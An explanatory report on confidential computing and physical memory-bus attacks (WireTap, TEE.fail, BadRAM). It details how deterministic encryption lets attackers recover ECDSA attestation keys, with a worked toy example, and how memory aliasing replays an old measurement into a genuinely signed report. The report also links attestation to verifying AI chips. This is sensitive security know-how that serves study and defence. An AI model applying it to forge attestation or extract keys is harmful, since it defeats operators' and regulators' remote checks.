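# Physical-access attacks on confidential computing and GPU attestation

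## How a remote machine proves what it is running

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running software on a computer that belongs to someone else while hiding the data from the computer's owner. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, keeps the machine's operating system out of the protected area, and signs a report of the software it started. A remote customer can check this report before sending anything secret. Intel and AMD build these techniques into their server processors, and Nvidia builds them into its data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation.

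In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from second-hand parts for under 1,000 dollars, that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. The researchers used it to recover secret keys used to authenticate Intel's signed reports, and could then produce valid reports for machines with no protection. The damage depends on what people had taken the reports to prove.

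### The renter's problem

Most cloud customers rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that divides the server among its tenants, can ordinarily read and write all of their memory. Customers can encrypt their files on disk and their traffic on the network, but ordinary programs compute on readable data, so the data must stay unencrypted in memory while they run. Cloud providers respond to this risk with background checks, access audits and segmented networks. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) object in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, that these controls are administrative and restrain the staff without reducing the hypervisor's powers.

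A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's own operating system and administrator should not be able to read or change. Its designers assume that the hypervisor may be hostile. A hostile hypervisor may pause, copy or restart the customer's virtual machine, choose which physical memory it uses and impersonate its devices, but still should not be able to learn its data or alter them unnoticed. The designers do not promise that the machine will keep running because, as Asad and colleagues put it, nobody can guarantee availability against "an adversary who controls the power switch".

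### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program, and this kind of TEE is called an enclave. The operating system stays outside it, which keeps the trusted code small. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that first appeared in 2021, lists fingerprint matching, password vaults, blockchain wallets and copy protection for films among the uses of SGX. These are small jobs, and SGX began on PCs with little protected memory. Even on servers, according to Intel, protected memory was limited to 256 MB before the 3rd Gen Xeon Scalable processors.

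Intel has since dropped SGX from its Core processors for PCs and expanded its protected memory on servers to as much as 512 GB per processor. It did this by replacing the memory-encryption engine. The old engine also detected altered data (integrity) and old data passed off as current (freshness). According to a comparison by Johnson and colleagues, the server version still provides both protections against software attacks, but not against hardware attacks.

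A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Customers can move existing software into one with few changes, but they must trust much more code inside the boundary. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). According to AMD, the EPYC 7001 series encrypted the virtual machine's memory, the 7002 series also encrypted the processor's registers, and the 7003 series added protection against interference by the hypervisor and signed reports for the customer.

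| Technology | What one TEE holds | Server processors that offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program | Xeon, with large protected memory from the 3rd Gen Scalable line onward |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Some 3rd Gen Xeon Scalable models; 4th Gen and later |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | EPYC 7003 series and later |

Intel writes that TDX began with 4th Gen Xeon, but its table of models includes a few from the 3rd Gen. Xeon 6+, which Intel is now launching, still supports both SGX and TDX. The type of memory also matters for physical attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) places WireTap and Battering RAM, the first two attacks of that year, on 3rd Gen Xeon machines with DDR4 memory, and the TEE.fail attack on later generations, which use DDR5.

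### Where the data is readable

Data is readable inside the processor package and encrypted outside it. The package is the sealed component that contains the cores, their caches and the memory controller. The memory modules sit outside it in slots on the circuit board, and the memory bus is the wiring that connects them to the package.

Suppose a program in an SEV-SNP virtual machine stores a patient's date of birth. The value passes through a register and into a cache, unencrypted in both. When it leaves the cache for the memory modules, it carries a tag identifying its virtual machine. The memory controller uses the tag to select that machine's key and encrypts the value with the AES cipher. It mixes in the physical address so that the same data at two addresses gives different ciphertexts. Only ciphertext crosses the bus and is stored in the module. The controller decrypts the value when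 it is read back. The keys come from a random number generator in the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, and software on the main cores cannot access them.

Data is encrypted only when it leaves the processor package, partly because encrypting at every cache access would slow the processor unacceptably and partly because designers trust the package. Inside it, access rules rather than encryption keep programs apart. Johnson and colleagues say this explicitly of SGX, where all enclaves on a machine share one memory key and the processor refuses requests from software that has no right to a given cache line. Access rules therefore defend against malicious programs, encryption defends against a person with a probe on the bus, and either defence can fail while the other holds.

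The hypervisor could also tamper with encrypted memory without decrypting it. It decides which physical page backs each address the customer's machine uses, so it could swap two pages or replace current ciphertext with an older version. SEV-SNP counters this with the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every 4 KB page recording which virtual machine owns it and the address where it belongs. The processor checks the entry at each access to private memory. To reassign a page, the hypervisor has to use an instruction that also clears a "validated" mark in the entry. Only the customer's machine can set the mark again, and it gets a fault when it next touches the page. The check covers the page's ownership and position but does not compare its contents with what the customer's machine last wrote there.

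This protection doesn't cover data sent to a disk or a network, so the software in the virtual machine has to encrypt that data separately, as it would on any computer.

### One attestation from start to finish

Encrypted memory is of little use to a customer who cannot tell whether the encryption is on. An operator could run the software unprotected and lie about it, or alter the software before loading it. Attestation addresses this by having the device sign a report of its identity and the software it started, which someone elsewhere checks. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party acts on the result. One of the RFC's examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send records to a machine it does not know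 to be in a good state. Suppose a hospital wants to run a diagnostic model on patient records, using a rented AMD server, and acts as its own verifier.

The procedure begins before the virtual machine runs. The Secure Processor loads the initial software one page at a time and keeps a running cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the input changes. Asad and colleagues give the rule, which in symbols is

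$$d_i = \mathrm{SHA384}\big(d_{i-1},\ \mathrm{SHA384}(p_i),\ a_i,\ t_i,\ v_i\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the content of the page, $a_i$ the address where it goes, $t_i$ its type and $v_i$ the permissions on it. (A few special pages, such as one that holds fresh random keys, enter without their content.) Since every step takes in the previous result, altering one byte of a hashed page, moving a page or loading the pages in another order changes the final value. That value is the measurement. In a typical launch it covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the starting state of the processor. It does not cover programs that the machine fetches later, unless the measured software itself checks them.

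The hospital now sends a random number. The virtual machine generates a new public and private key pair and asks the Secure Processor for a report. The virtual machine can include 64 bytes of its choice in the report, and it uses them for a hash of the random number and the new public key. The random number shows that the report is new, not a replay. The public key ties the report to this conversation, so the hospital knows which software it is communicating with. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings, then signs the report, which is about a kilobyte long, with the attestation key. It derives that key from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture and from the current firmware version, so no two chips share a key and a firmware update produces a new one. Intel calls the equivalent signed report a quote, and Intel machines produce quotes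 through special enclaves with their own key hierarchy.

The hospital has no reason yet to trust the chip's signature, so AMD supplies a certificate for the chip's public key. AMD signs that certificate with an intermediate key for the processor family, and signs the intermediate key with its root key. The hospital checks each signature up to the root, then compares the root with a copy it already holds, because a root fetched over the network could be an impostor's. It also checks whether AMD has revoked any key in the chain.

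A valid signature shows that the report came from an AMD chip, provided the signing key has stayed secret. The hospital must then check that the measurement equals the one it expects, that debugging mode is off, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the 64 bytes match its random number and the public key it received. The hospital, or someone it trusts, has to compute the expected measurement from the same software components, and a single timestamp left in a binary by the compiler is enough to change the result.

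If everything agrees, the hospital encrypts the key to the patient records so that only the new private key can decrypt it, then sends it to the rented machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same step for machine-learning models, where a manufacturer's service releases a model, or the key to one, after the device passes its check. Before this step, the rented machine holds nothing worth stealing. A forged report is valuable to an attacker because a verifier that accepts it sends them the secret, so they don't have to break encrypted memory to get it.

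Even a genuine report only identifies the software. It doesn't show that the software is secure, because a kernel with a back door gets as accurate a measurement as a sound one. A report made at start-up also doesn't show whether someone later broke into the machine through a bug in that software.

### AI chips

Nvidia's confidential computing mode, introduced with the Hopper generation (the H100), extends the protected area from the processor to the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), who analysed the system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe a GPU that depends on a confidential virtual machine on the host. Nvidia's driver inside that machine agrees on session keys with the GPU, and each side encrypts what it sends across PCIe, the link between them. A firewall in the GPU keeps the host out of the protected GPU memory and most control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned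 the H100's register space, 7.94% of reads returned non-zero values with the mode off and 0.02% with it on. The GPU also has a device key and signs its own report, which software in the virtual machine can check. Data in the H100's memory, which shares a package with the chip, is unencrypted, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, is also unprotected. It reports that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Measurements by Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confirm the NVLink encryption but not the memory encryption, since they trace overhead only to encrypted links. With good configuration, they lost about 1 to 3% of throughput when running language models and 10 to 13% when training on eight GPUs.

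People who want to govern AI chips became interested in attestation because, like the renter, they need to check machines from a distance. A government that restricts exports of advanced chips, or a group of states that agrees to limit large training runs, would want to know which chips are running and what they compute, but could not station an inspector at every rack. A signed report that anyone can check remotely seems to offer part of a solution, and it need not expose the owner's data or models to the inspector. But the owner of a regulated chip may have a strong incentive to falsify the report, whereas a cloud company risks losing customers if it spies on them. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a manufacturer wants to protect a model inside devices it has already sold and the possible attackers include the customer.

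### Isolation, software and custody

A verifier may take a valid report as the answer to three separate questions: whether the memory is isolated, what software is running, and who physically holds the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, distinguishes these questions and says that almost every discussion of TEEs conflates them.

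The attestation report records that a genuine processor had its isolation protection switched on. Whether that protection can withstand a given attacker depends on the engineering, and a chip with a flawed cipher mode signs the same report before and after someone discovers the flaw. The measurement in the report is direct evidence about the software, but it is only as reliable as the signing key is secret. The basic report contains no information about custody, meaning physical control of the machine as distinct from control of its software. An AMD report can include an identifier for the chip, but the identifier doesn't show where the chip is.

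Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines start from. The essay explains that someone can boot this firmware on a TDX machine in a basement and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre, because Google adds nothing to the attestation as the operator of the hardware.

The omission would matter less if the designs resisted attacks by whoever has the machine, but the vendors exclude physical attacks of this sort from their threat models. Asad and colleagues point out the odd result that a cloud customer distrusts the provider as operator of the hypervisor but trusts the same company not to tamper with the hardware. Many blockchain networks lack even this trusted custodian. Chuang and colleagues note that these networks often admit any machine that presents a trusted attestation, wherever it is located, and so treat the report as evidence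 of trustworthy custody as well.

The three matters also depend on one another. An attacker with physical possession of the server can monitor the memory bus for as long as they like. If signing leaves a pattern on the bus that lets them reconstruct the key, they can sign a report containing any measurement and run the software it names without isolation.

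## Deterministic memory encryption and the attacks that read the bus

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so under one key, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone who records the memory bus during signing can't decrypt the data, but they can tell when a value repeats at an address, which is enough to recover some signing keys.

### What the ciphertext depends on

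The AES cipher encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Cryptographers call the input that the memory controller derives from the physical address a tweak. It also stops an attacker from copying an encrypted block to another address, where it would otherwise still decrypt properly. Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues (2022), in *Cipherfix*, describe AMD's construction, which combines the tweak with the data before encryption and with the result afterwards:

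$$C = \mathrm{AES}_K\big(P \oplus T(a)\big) \oplus T(a)$$

Here $P$ is the data, $a$ the physical address, $K$ the key, $T(a)$ the tweak and $C$ the ciphertext. The symbol $\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 for each bit where two numbers differ. AMD computes the tweak from the address and a random seed that the machine picks when it boots. Cryptographers call this encryption mode XEX. Asad and colleagues report that AMD's newer server processors can use XTS, a standardised version of XEX, with a longer key. Intel's servers also use XTS.

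The formula takes in the key, the address and the data, and nothing that changes with time. A processor could add such an input, for instance a counter $v$ that goes up at every write to the address:

$$C = \mathrm{AES}_K\big(P \oplus T(a,v)\big) \oplus T(a,v)$$

If the tweak changed at every write, writing the same data twice would give two unrelated ciphertexts. Intel's earlier SGX for PCs did change its tweak this way, as Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor*.

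On a TDX machine, Chuang and colleagues recorded one block on the bus while it held all zeros, then all ones, then all zeros again. The first and third ciphertexts were identical. With a counter in the tweak, all three would have differed. The group had earlier found the same behaviour in SGX on older servers. According to He's analysis in *From WireTap to TEE.fail*, they also found that the ciphertext depended on the physical address but not on the virtual address, which is the one the program uses. That helps an attacker, because the operating system decides which physical address a program's data gets.

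### Why a repeat gives away a secret

A program whose branches or memory addresses depend on a key reveals something about that key through its timing and cache use, even to an attacker who cannot read its data. The standard defence is constant-time code, in which neither branches nor addresses depend on secrets. The values that such code writes to memory still depend on secrets, and programmers relied on memory encryption to hide them.

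Constant-time code can still leak secrets when memory encryption is deterministic. Suppose a routine must swap two numbers, $p$ and $q$, only if a secret bit $b$ is 1. An ordinary "if" would reveal the bit through timing, so the constant-time version computes a value $\delta$, equal to $p \oplus q$ when $b$ is 1 and to zero when $b$ is 0, and then replaces $p$ with $p \oplus \delta$ and $q$ with $q \oplus \delta$. With $p = 0101$ and $q = 0011$ in binary, $p \oplus q$ is 0110, so the routine writes 0011 where $p$ was if $b$ is 1 and rewrites 0101 if $b$ is 0. It performs the same steps on the same addresses either way, but rewriting the same value at the same address leaves the ciphertext unchanged. In Wichelmann and colleagues' example, the ciphertext of $p$ stays at e4c80f2a when the bit is 0 and becomes aa2f2a61 when it is 1. An observer can therefore learn the bit without knowing $p$,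 $q$ or the encryption key. If a routine makes one such swap for every bit of a private key, the observer can recover the whole key.

Researchers call this a collision attack because it requires only knowing that two ciphertexts are equal. In a dictionary attack, the observer also knows the plaintext of some ciphertexts and recognises it whenever it reappears at the same address. Both come from earlier work on AMD machines that needed no hardware device. SEV-SNP stopped the hypervisor from changing a customer's encrypted memory but still let it read the ciphertext, which researchers used to extract keys from constant-time libraries. They could also recover values that a program held only in registers, because the operating system inside the virtual machine saves the registers to memory whenever it switches between programs, and a hostile hypervisor can provoke those switches.

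A dictionary is useful only for data that the attacker can guess. A block of 16 bytes has $2^{128}$ possible contents, so no dictionary will contain a random encryption key stored in memory. But a patient's date of birth in a block of otherwise predictable bytes has perhaps 40,000 plausible values, and an attacker who can have chosen values encrypted at the same address could record the ciphertext of each one. Intel describes the 2025 attacks as building a dictionary for "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. Even a signing key can be vulnerable, because the arithmetic of signing breaks a large secret into small pieces that each have few possible values.

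### From ciphertexts to a private key

Intel's and AMD's attestation reports are signed with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. The starting point $G$ is public, and $kG$ means $k$ copies of $G$ added together. When the numbers are large, nobody knows a practical way to find $k$ from $kG$ on an ordinary computer. Repeatedly adding $G$ leads back to the start after $n$ steps, so the signer does arithmetic modulo $n$, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$.

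The signer's private key is a number $d$. For each signature the signer picks a new secret number $k$, computes the point $kG$ and takes its first coordinate as $r$. If $h$ is the hash of the message, the second half of the signature is

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n$$

where $k^{-1}$ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by $k$. The signer publishes $r$ and $s$, and anyone can compute $h$. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, $k$ and $d$. Anyone who learns $k$ can rearrange it:

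$$d = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod n$$

So the signer has to protect $k$ as carefully as the private key, even though it serves for only one signature.

The routine computes $kG$ by splitting $k$ into digits of a few bits each, since adding $G$ repeatedly would take far too long. It prepares a short table of the multiples of $G$ that a digit can select, then works through the digits from the most significant down. At each digit, it multiplies its running total by a fixed power of two, copies the matching table entry into a temporary variable, and adds that entry to the total. The table entries are public and only their order is secret, but the routine writes them in that order to the temporary variable, which stays at the same address.

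A curve small enough to check by hand is $y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2$ with coordinates modulo 17. Its starting point is $G = (5,1)$ and $n$ is 19. Let the private key be $d = 7$, the message hash $h = 10$ and the one-time secret $k = 11$. In two-bit digits, 11 is 2 followed by 3, because $11 = 4 \times 2 + 3$. The routine fetches $2G$, multiplies by four to get $8G$, fetches $3G$ and adds it. The result is $11G = (13,10)$, so $r = 13$. Since $7 \times 11 = 77$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 19, $k^{-1}$ is 7, and

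$$s = 7 \times (10 + 13 \times 7) = 707 \equiv 4 \pmod{19}$$

The attacker has beforehand written each of the four possible entries to the address that the temporary variable will occupy, and noted the ciphertexts. (Those below are invented, and shortened to one byte.)

| Digit | Table entry | Ciphertext at this address |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero, the neutral point | 4b |
| 1 | $G = (5,1)$ | c9 |
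| 2 | $2G = (6,3)$ | 1e |
| 3 | $3G = (10,6)$ | a7 |

While the machine signs, 1e and then a7 cross the bus, so the digits are 2 and 3, and $k$ is 11. The inverse of 13 modulo 19 is 3, so the attacker computes $d = 3 \times (4 \times 11 - 10) = 102$, which is 7 modulo 19.

According to the analysis by He, the digits in Intel's signing software run from −16 to 16, so the dictionary needs 33 entries. A 256-bit $k$ has about 52 such digits. To fill the dictionary, the attackers ran their own enclave, which wrote the 33 points to the right physical address. Because the enclaves share the SGX memory key, the ciphertexts from the attackers' enclave match those from Intel's. On servers, the quote also carries its signature unencrypted, which gives the attackers $r$ and $s$.

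The attackers never learn the memory key. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* misreads the final steps as comparing known data with its ciphertext to "compute the encryption key" and then decrypting the rest. AES is designed to keep its key secret from someone who has any number of matching inputs and outputs, and these attacks do not weaken it. The attackers can therefore recognise only the values in their dictionary, whereas the memory key would let them read everything on the module.

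### Addresses first, then ciphertexts

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) were the first to show, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, that someone could take an enclave's data off the bus. They attacked SGX on a desktop processor with DDR4 memory by recording the addresses, which leave the processor unencrypted, and made no use of ciphertexts. One target was a spell-checker running in an enclave. It keeps its dictionary in a table where each word has a known location, so the locations it reads show which words are in the document. The other was Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. In this test it held an index of the words in a collection of emails.

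Their main difficulty was the cache, since data already inside the processor does not cross the bus. At first they recovered 44% of a document of 10,000 random words and 34% of the queries to Memcached. They then modified the SGX driver, part of the operating system, so that the pages of interest competed for a small part of the cache, which raised the rates to 96% and 82%. *The Wizard of Oz* was harder to recover because its common words stayed in the cache, and the researchers recovered 85% of it only after other programs pushed the spell-checker's data out of it. The spell-checker ran at most 36% slower, which would be hard to notice. The team had limited access to an analyser belonging to the memory maker SK Hynix and ran each test only once.

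Later writers took a price of about 170,000 dollars for such equipment from this study, and Chuang and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated. It was the purchase price of one commercial analyser. Lee and colleagues also listed two others that could be rented for 6,500 and 8,000 dollars a month, so a small company could already afford the equipment by 2019.

WireTap, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025, used ciphertexts to recover the attestation key of an Intel server with SGX and DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack targeted the Quoting Enclave, the Intel program that signs quotes. The attackers needed access to the memory slots and control of the operating system. They had the operating system put the signing routine's temporary variable on the memory module they were monitoring, paused the enclave after each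 digit, and emptied the cache so that the variable had to cross the bus. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the equipment cost less than 1,000 dollars and the researchers had the key within 45 minutes. Kaspersky attributes half of the budget to a roughly 25-year-old logic analyser, a device that records digital signals.

WireTap left open whether newer machines were safe. Before TEE.fail, Kaspersky noted that nobody had yet compromised DDR5 and credited its redesigned modules and higher speed. On 28 October 2025, TEE.fail showed that DDR5 machines were vulnerable too. Chuang and colleagues, who were the WireTap group and one more collaborator, read DDR5 traffic on a 5th Gen Xeon and on an AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores, again for under 1,000 dollars. On the Intel machine they attacked the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which certifies the keys that sign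 quotes. SGX and TDX both depend on this enclave. They recovered its private key from one signing operation and could then certify signing keys they had made themselves. A news report excerpted in Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* calls it a "three-minute attack", which presumably excludes the time to prepare the machine.

Besides attacking Intel's own enclaves, the researchers extracted a private key directly from an enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network for confidential contracts. They did this without using the attestation keys, so repairing Intel's signing software would not protect customers whose own programs handle keys in the same way.

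On the AMD machine, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while its constant-time ECDSA code ran in a confidential virtual machine. Each SEV-SNP virtual machine has its own memory key, so attackers can't prepare a dictionary in a virtual machine of their own, as they can in an SGX enclave, and must instead work from values that recur in the victim's memory. The result is also narrower than on Intel. The attack exposed what an AMD customer computes but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, which stays with the Secure Processor. SGX and TDX handle their attestation keys in main memory, where, as Sakurai notes, someone on the bus can reach them.

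### Why Ciphertext Hiding did not help

AMD had already responded to the attacks in which the hypervisor read ciphertexts. Its Zen 5 server processors offer Ciphertext Hiding, with which the memory controller blocks all software outside a virtual machine from reading that machine's ciphertext. A customer can require the feature before launch, and the attestation report records whether it is on. Asad and colleagues write that hardware has since closed the ciphertext side channel, meaning the route through the hypervisor.

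The feature restricts who can read memory through the memory controller. It does not change the encryption, so the same ciphertexts still travel to and from the module, and equal data at the same address still produce equal ciphertexts. An interposer captures them on the bus without sending the controller a request. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a study of AMD's firmware, states that TEE.fail bypassed the hiding and made the older attacks possible again. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data and announces no mitigation.

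A customer who checks for Ciphertext Hiding therefore learns whether the hypervisor can read the encrypted memory, but nothing about what an attacker can read from the bus. Changing what crosses the bus would require a different encryption engine. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot supply one for its current processors by updating the microcode, the built-in low-level instructions that it can change after sale.

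### What the attacker has to control

Both 2025 attacks require control of the operating system as well as physical access to the memory slot. The attacker uses the operating system to place the victim's data on the right module, pause the victim at the right moments and clear the cache. A TEE is supposed to withstand a hostile operating system, but in a cloud data centre the requirement does reduce the number of people who could carry out the attacks. A technician who can open a server may not have administrator rights on it, and an administrator may never enter the building, whereas someone who owns the machine has both kinds of access.

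The device also captures traffic from only part of the memory. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, which means 16 channels on DDR5, and the TEE.fail equipment observed one. This hardly matters for stealing a key, because the operating system can place the few relevant pages on that channel, but it would limit an attacker trying to copy a large body of data, such as the weights of an AI model. The dictionary would be of little use for such copying anyway.

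Both teams slowed the memory down so that old equipment could keep up. Keysight (2025), a maker of test instruments, and Kaspersky give WireTap's speed as 1,333 million transfers a second, against a normal range for DDR4 of 1,600 to 3,200. The WireTap researchers therefore suggest that processors require higher speeds. That would make the attack more expensive but would not remove the weakness. One of the analysers that Lee and colleagues found for rent in 2019 could already sample at the clock rate of the fastest memory in that range. However, recording data is more demanding than recording addresses. Lee and colleagues calculated that the memory they considered would produce 17.88 gigabytes a second on the data lines and 4.47 on the address lines.

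No one has reported either attack being used outside a laboratory. Kaspersky considers such use unlikely because the data would have to be extremely valuable to justify tampering with hardware. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, since a passive device reads the bus traffic without changing it. In both attacks, the Intel machines had fully trusted status when the researchers extracted the machines' keys, so a remote verifier checking the attestation would have found nothing wrong.

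### Hiding the repeats in software

If the hardware encrypts equal data to equal ciphertexts, a program can protect itself by never writing equal data. *Zebrafix* (Pätschke, Wichelmann and Eisenbarth, 2025) compares three ways to do this. A program can move a variable to a new address at each write, which works for a few well-defined structures in an operating system but is impractical for programs in general. It can instead combine each value with a random mask before storing it, or reserve part of each block for a counter that increases with every write.

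Wichelmann and colleagues built a tool that adds masks to existing programs. Whenever an instruction writes secret data, the tool draws a random mask $M$, stores $P \oplus M$ in place of $P$, and keeps $M$ elsewhere in memory so the value can be read back. In tests, the fastest version made common cryptographic routines 2.4 times slower on average, and the slowest made them 17.5 times slower. Most of the slowdown comes from generating the masks, which limits how much better engineering can reduce it. Short values remain a problem because a one-byte mask has only 256 possibilities, so a repeat is likely after about 16 writes. In one encryption routine where two thirds of all writes were a single byte long, the two faster versions left several thousand collisions. The slowest version reduces these by masking neighbouring bytes at the same time.

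A counter can replace the random numbers used in masking. *Zebrafix* splits each 16-byte block into eight bytes of data and eight of counter, which allows $2^{64}$ writes before any ciphertext has to repeat. Pätschke and colleagues found this much faster than masking. However, protected data take up twice the space, and the compiler has to change every instruction that accesses them. The compiled code also has to write the counter and the data in a single step, because two separate writes would expose the data under an unchanged counter. Pätschke and colleagues found these changes difficult to automate in languages such as C, where programs often treat memory as plain bytes.

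Both tools defend against a hypervisor that reads ciphertexts, and *Zebrafix* explicitly excludes physical attacks. A passive interposer collects the same ciphertexts, so in principle the same methods should work against it, although neither paper tests this. The methods would be most practical in a signing enclave, which runs briefly and handles few secrets. The WireTap researchers similarly recommend including enough randomness in every encrypted block. They also propose encrypting the signature inside the quote, so that an attacker who has found $k$ would not learn $s$. But an attacker can pose as a customer and request a quote, so this helps only if the party that decrypts the signature is one the attacker cannot impersonate.

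Converting a whole virtual machine, including an operating system and libraries that nobody has rewritten, takes much more work and is much more likely to miss something. Even a complete conversion would leave the addresses unencrypted, and Lee and colleagues needed only the addresses. It would also fail against a device that alters the traffic, because a module that returns an old block with its old mask or counter gives the program a valid but outdated value.

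## Freshness and the attacks that make a processor accept old memory

Freshness means that a system detects old data passed off as current. The memory encryption in today's Intel and AMD servers lacks it, so the processor decrypts outdated ciphertext as if it were current. To exploit this, an attacker has to change what the memory holds, not just record the memory bus. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and several partner institutions published three attacks that do this. BadRAM used memory modules that reported a false size, and AMD responded with a check at boot. Battering RAM evaded such checks on servers with DDR4 memory. DDRop then had comparable effects on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

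### Secret, unaltered and out of date

Suppose a program in a TEE protects a secret with a four-digit PIN and erases the secret after ten wrong guesses. It keeps the count of wrong guesses in encrypted memory. An attacker who can read and write that memory saves the count's ciphertext while the count is zero, makes nine wrong guesses and puts the saved ciphertext back. The program then reads a count of zero and allows nine more wrong guesses. By repeating this, the attacker can try all 10,000 PINs.

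The data is out of date, but the attacker has not decrypted it. It is also unaltered, in the sense that the program itself wrote exactly those bytes to that address.

The usual way to detect altered data is to store a short authentication code beside it, which the processor computes with a secret key $K$. For a ciphertext $C$ at address $a$, the code is

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a, C)$$

When the processor reads the data back, it recomputes the code and compares it with the stored one. Without the key, an attacker can't produce a matching code for ciphertext they invented or moved from another address. But they can restore an old ciphertext together with its old code, and the check will pass. In a design with an eight-byte code for every 64 bytes of data, the attacker saves and restores 72 bytes instead of 64.

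To catch this, the code has to include something that changes at every write, such as a counter $v$:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a, v, C)$$

The processor must also get the current value of $v$ from a source the attacker cannot roll back. Otherwise, the attacker can restore the old counter too. The original SGX for PCs did this with a tree of authentication codes whose root is stored inside the processor. Its designers did not accept the overhead of such a tree for the much larger memory of servers.

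An attacker gains more control by replaying old ciphertext than by altering ciphertext. If the attacker changes an AES ciphertext without knowing the key, the block decrypts to noise, and the program will probably crash. An old ciphertext decrypts to a meaningful value, which the attacker may be able to infer from what the program was doing at the time of the write. The attacker can choose only among values that the processor previously wrote to the same address under the same key, because the encryption also depends on the address.

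A hostile hypervisor ordinarily can't put an old ciphertext back, because the processor's access rules stop it from writing to a protected page. The processor applies those rules to addresses before a request goes out on the bus, so they work only if each address maps to its own memory cell and every write arrives. An attacker can get around them by making two addresses map to the same cell (aliasing) or by dropping writes.

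### Two addresses for one memory cell

Aliasing means two addresses lead to the same memory cell. For example, a module with eight cells needs three-bit addresses. If the processor treats the module as having sixteen cells, it sends four-bit addresses, and the module ignores the extra bit. Addresses 0101 and 1101 then both reach cell 5.

Now suppose that a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server keeps private data at 0101. The Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of every page, blocks the hypervisor's access to that address but lists 1101 as ordinary memory that the hypervisor may read and write. The hypervisor copies the ciphertext from 1101, waits until the virtual machine has updated its data, and writes the old ciphertext back. The virtual machine then gets the old value when it reads 0101. The table works correctly throughout, because every access follows its rules for the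 address used.

BadRAM created such aliases by making a memory module appear larger than it was. At start-up, the computer reads each module's size from a small chip on the module, called the SPD chip, and the researchers rewrote that chip's contents. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, the SPD technique is around 30 years old, and manufacturers often implement it carelessly. According to De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, the attack costs about 10 dollars in total and requires physical access to the module only once.

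Attackers don't need physical access to some machines. *Rogue Memory* explains that some memory makers fail to lock the SPD chip, and some manufacturers leave it unlocked on purpose so that software can control the coloured lights on gaming PCs. An attacker with administrator rights could then change the chip's contents from the operating system. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists two alternatives to physical access: control of the operating system on a machine with a non-compliant module, and control over updates to the start-up firmware. AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.3 out of 10.

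### An old measurement in a new report

BadRAM defeated attestation on AMD servers. The researchers' software first searched for the aliases that the false memory size had created. The researchers could then reach a virtual machine's measurement, which the processor keeps in protected memory until someone requests a report. Ars Technica's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* describes how they replaced a bad measurement with a copy of a good one.

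The attacker first launches the software the customer expects and saves the ciphertext of its measurement. They then launch a version with a back door. The AMD Secure Processor measures this version correctly, which would alert any customer who checked the result, so the attacker overwrites the new measurement with the saved ciphertext. The saved ciphertext still decrypts properly if the address and key are the same. When the customer asks for a report, the Secure Processor reads the old measurement and signs it with the genuine attestation key.

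The customer's random number doesn't expose the substitution because it shows only that the Secure Processor made the report recently, which is true even though the measurement inside is old. The attacker can substitute only measurements that the machine has computed at some point, but this hardly limits an operator, who receives the customer's software in order to run it.

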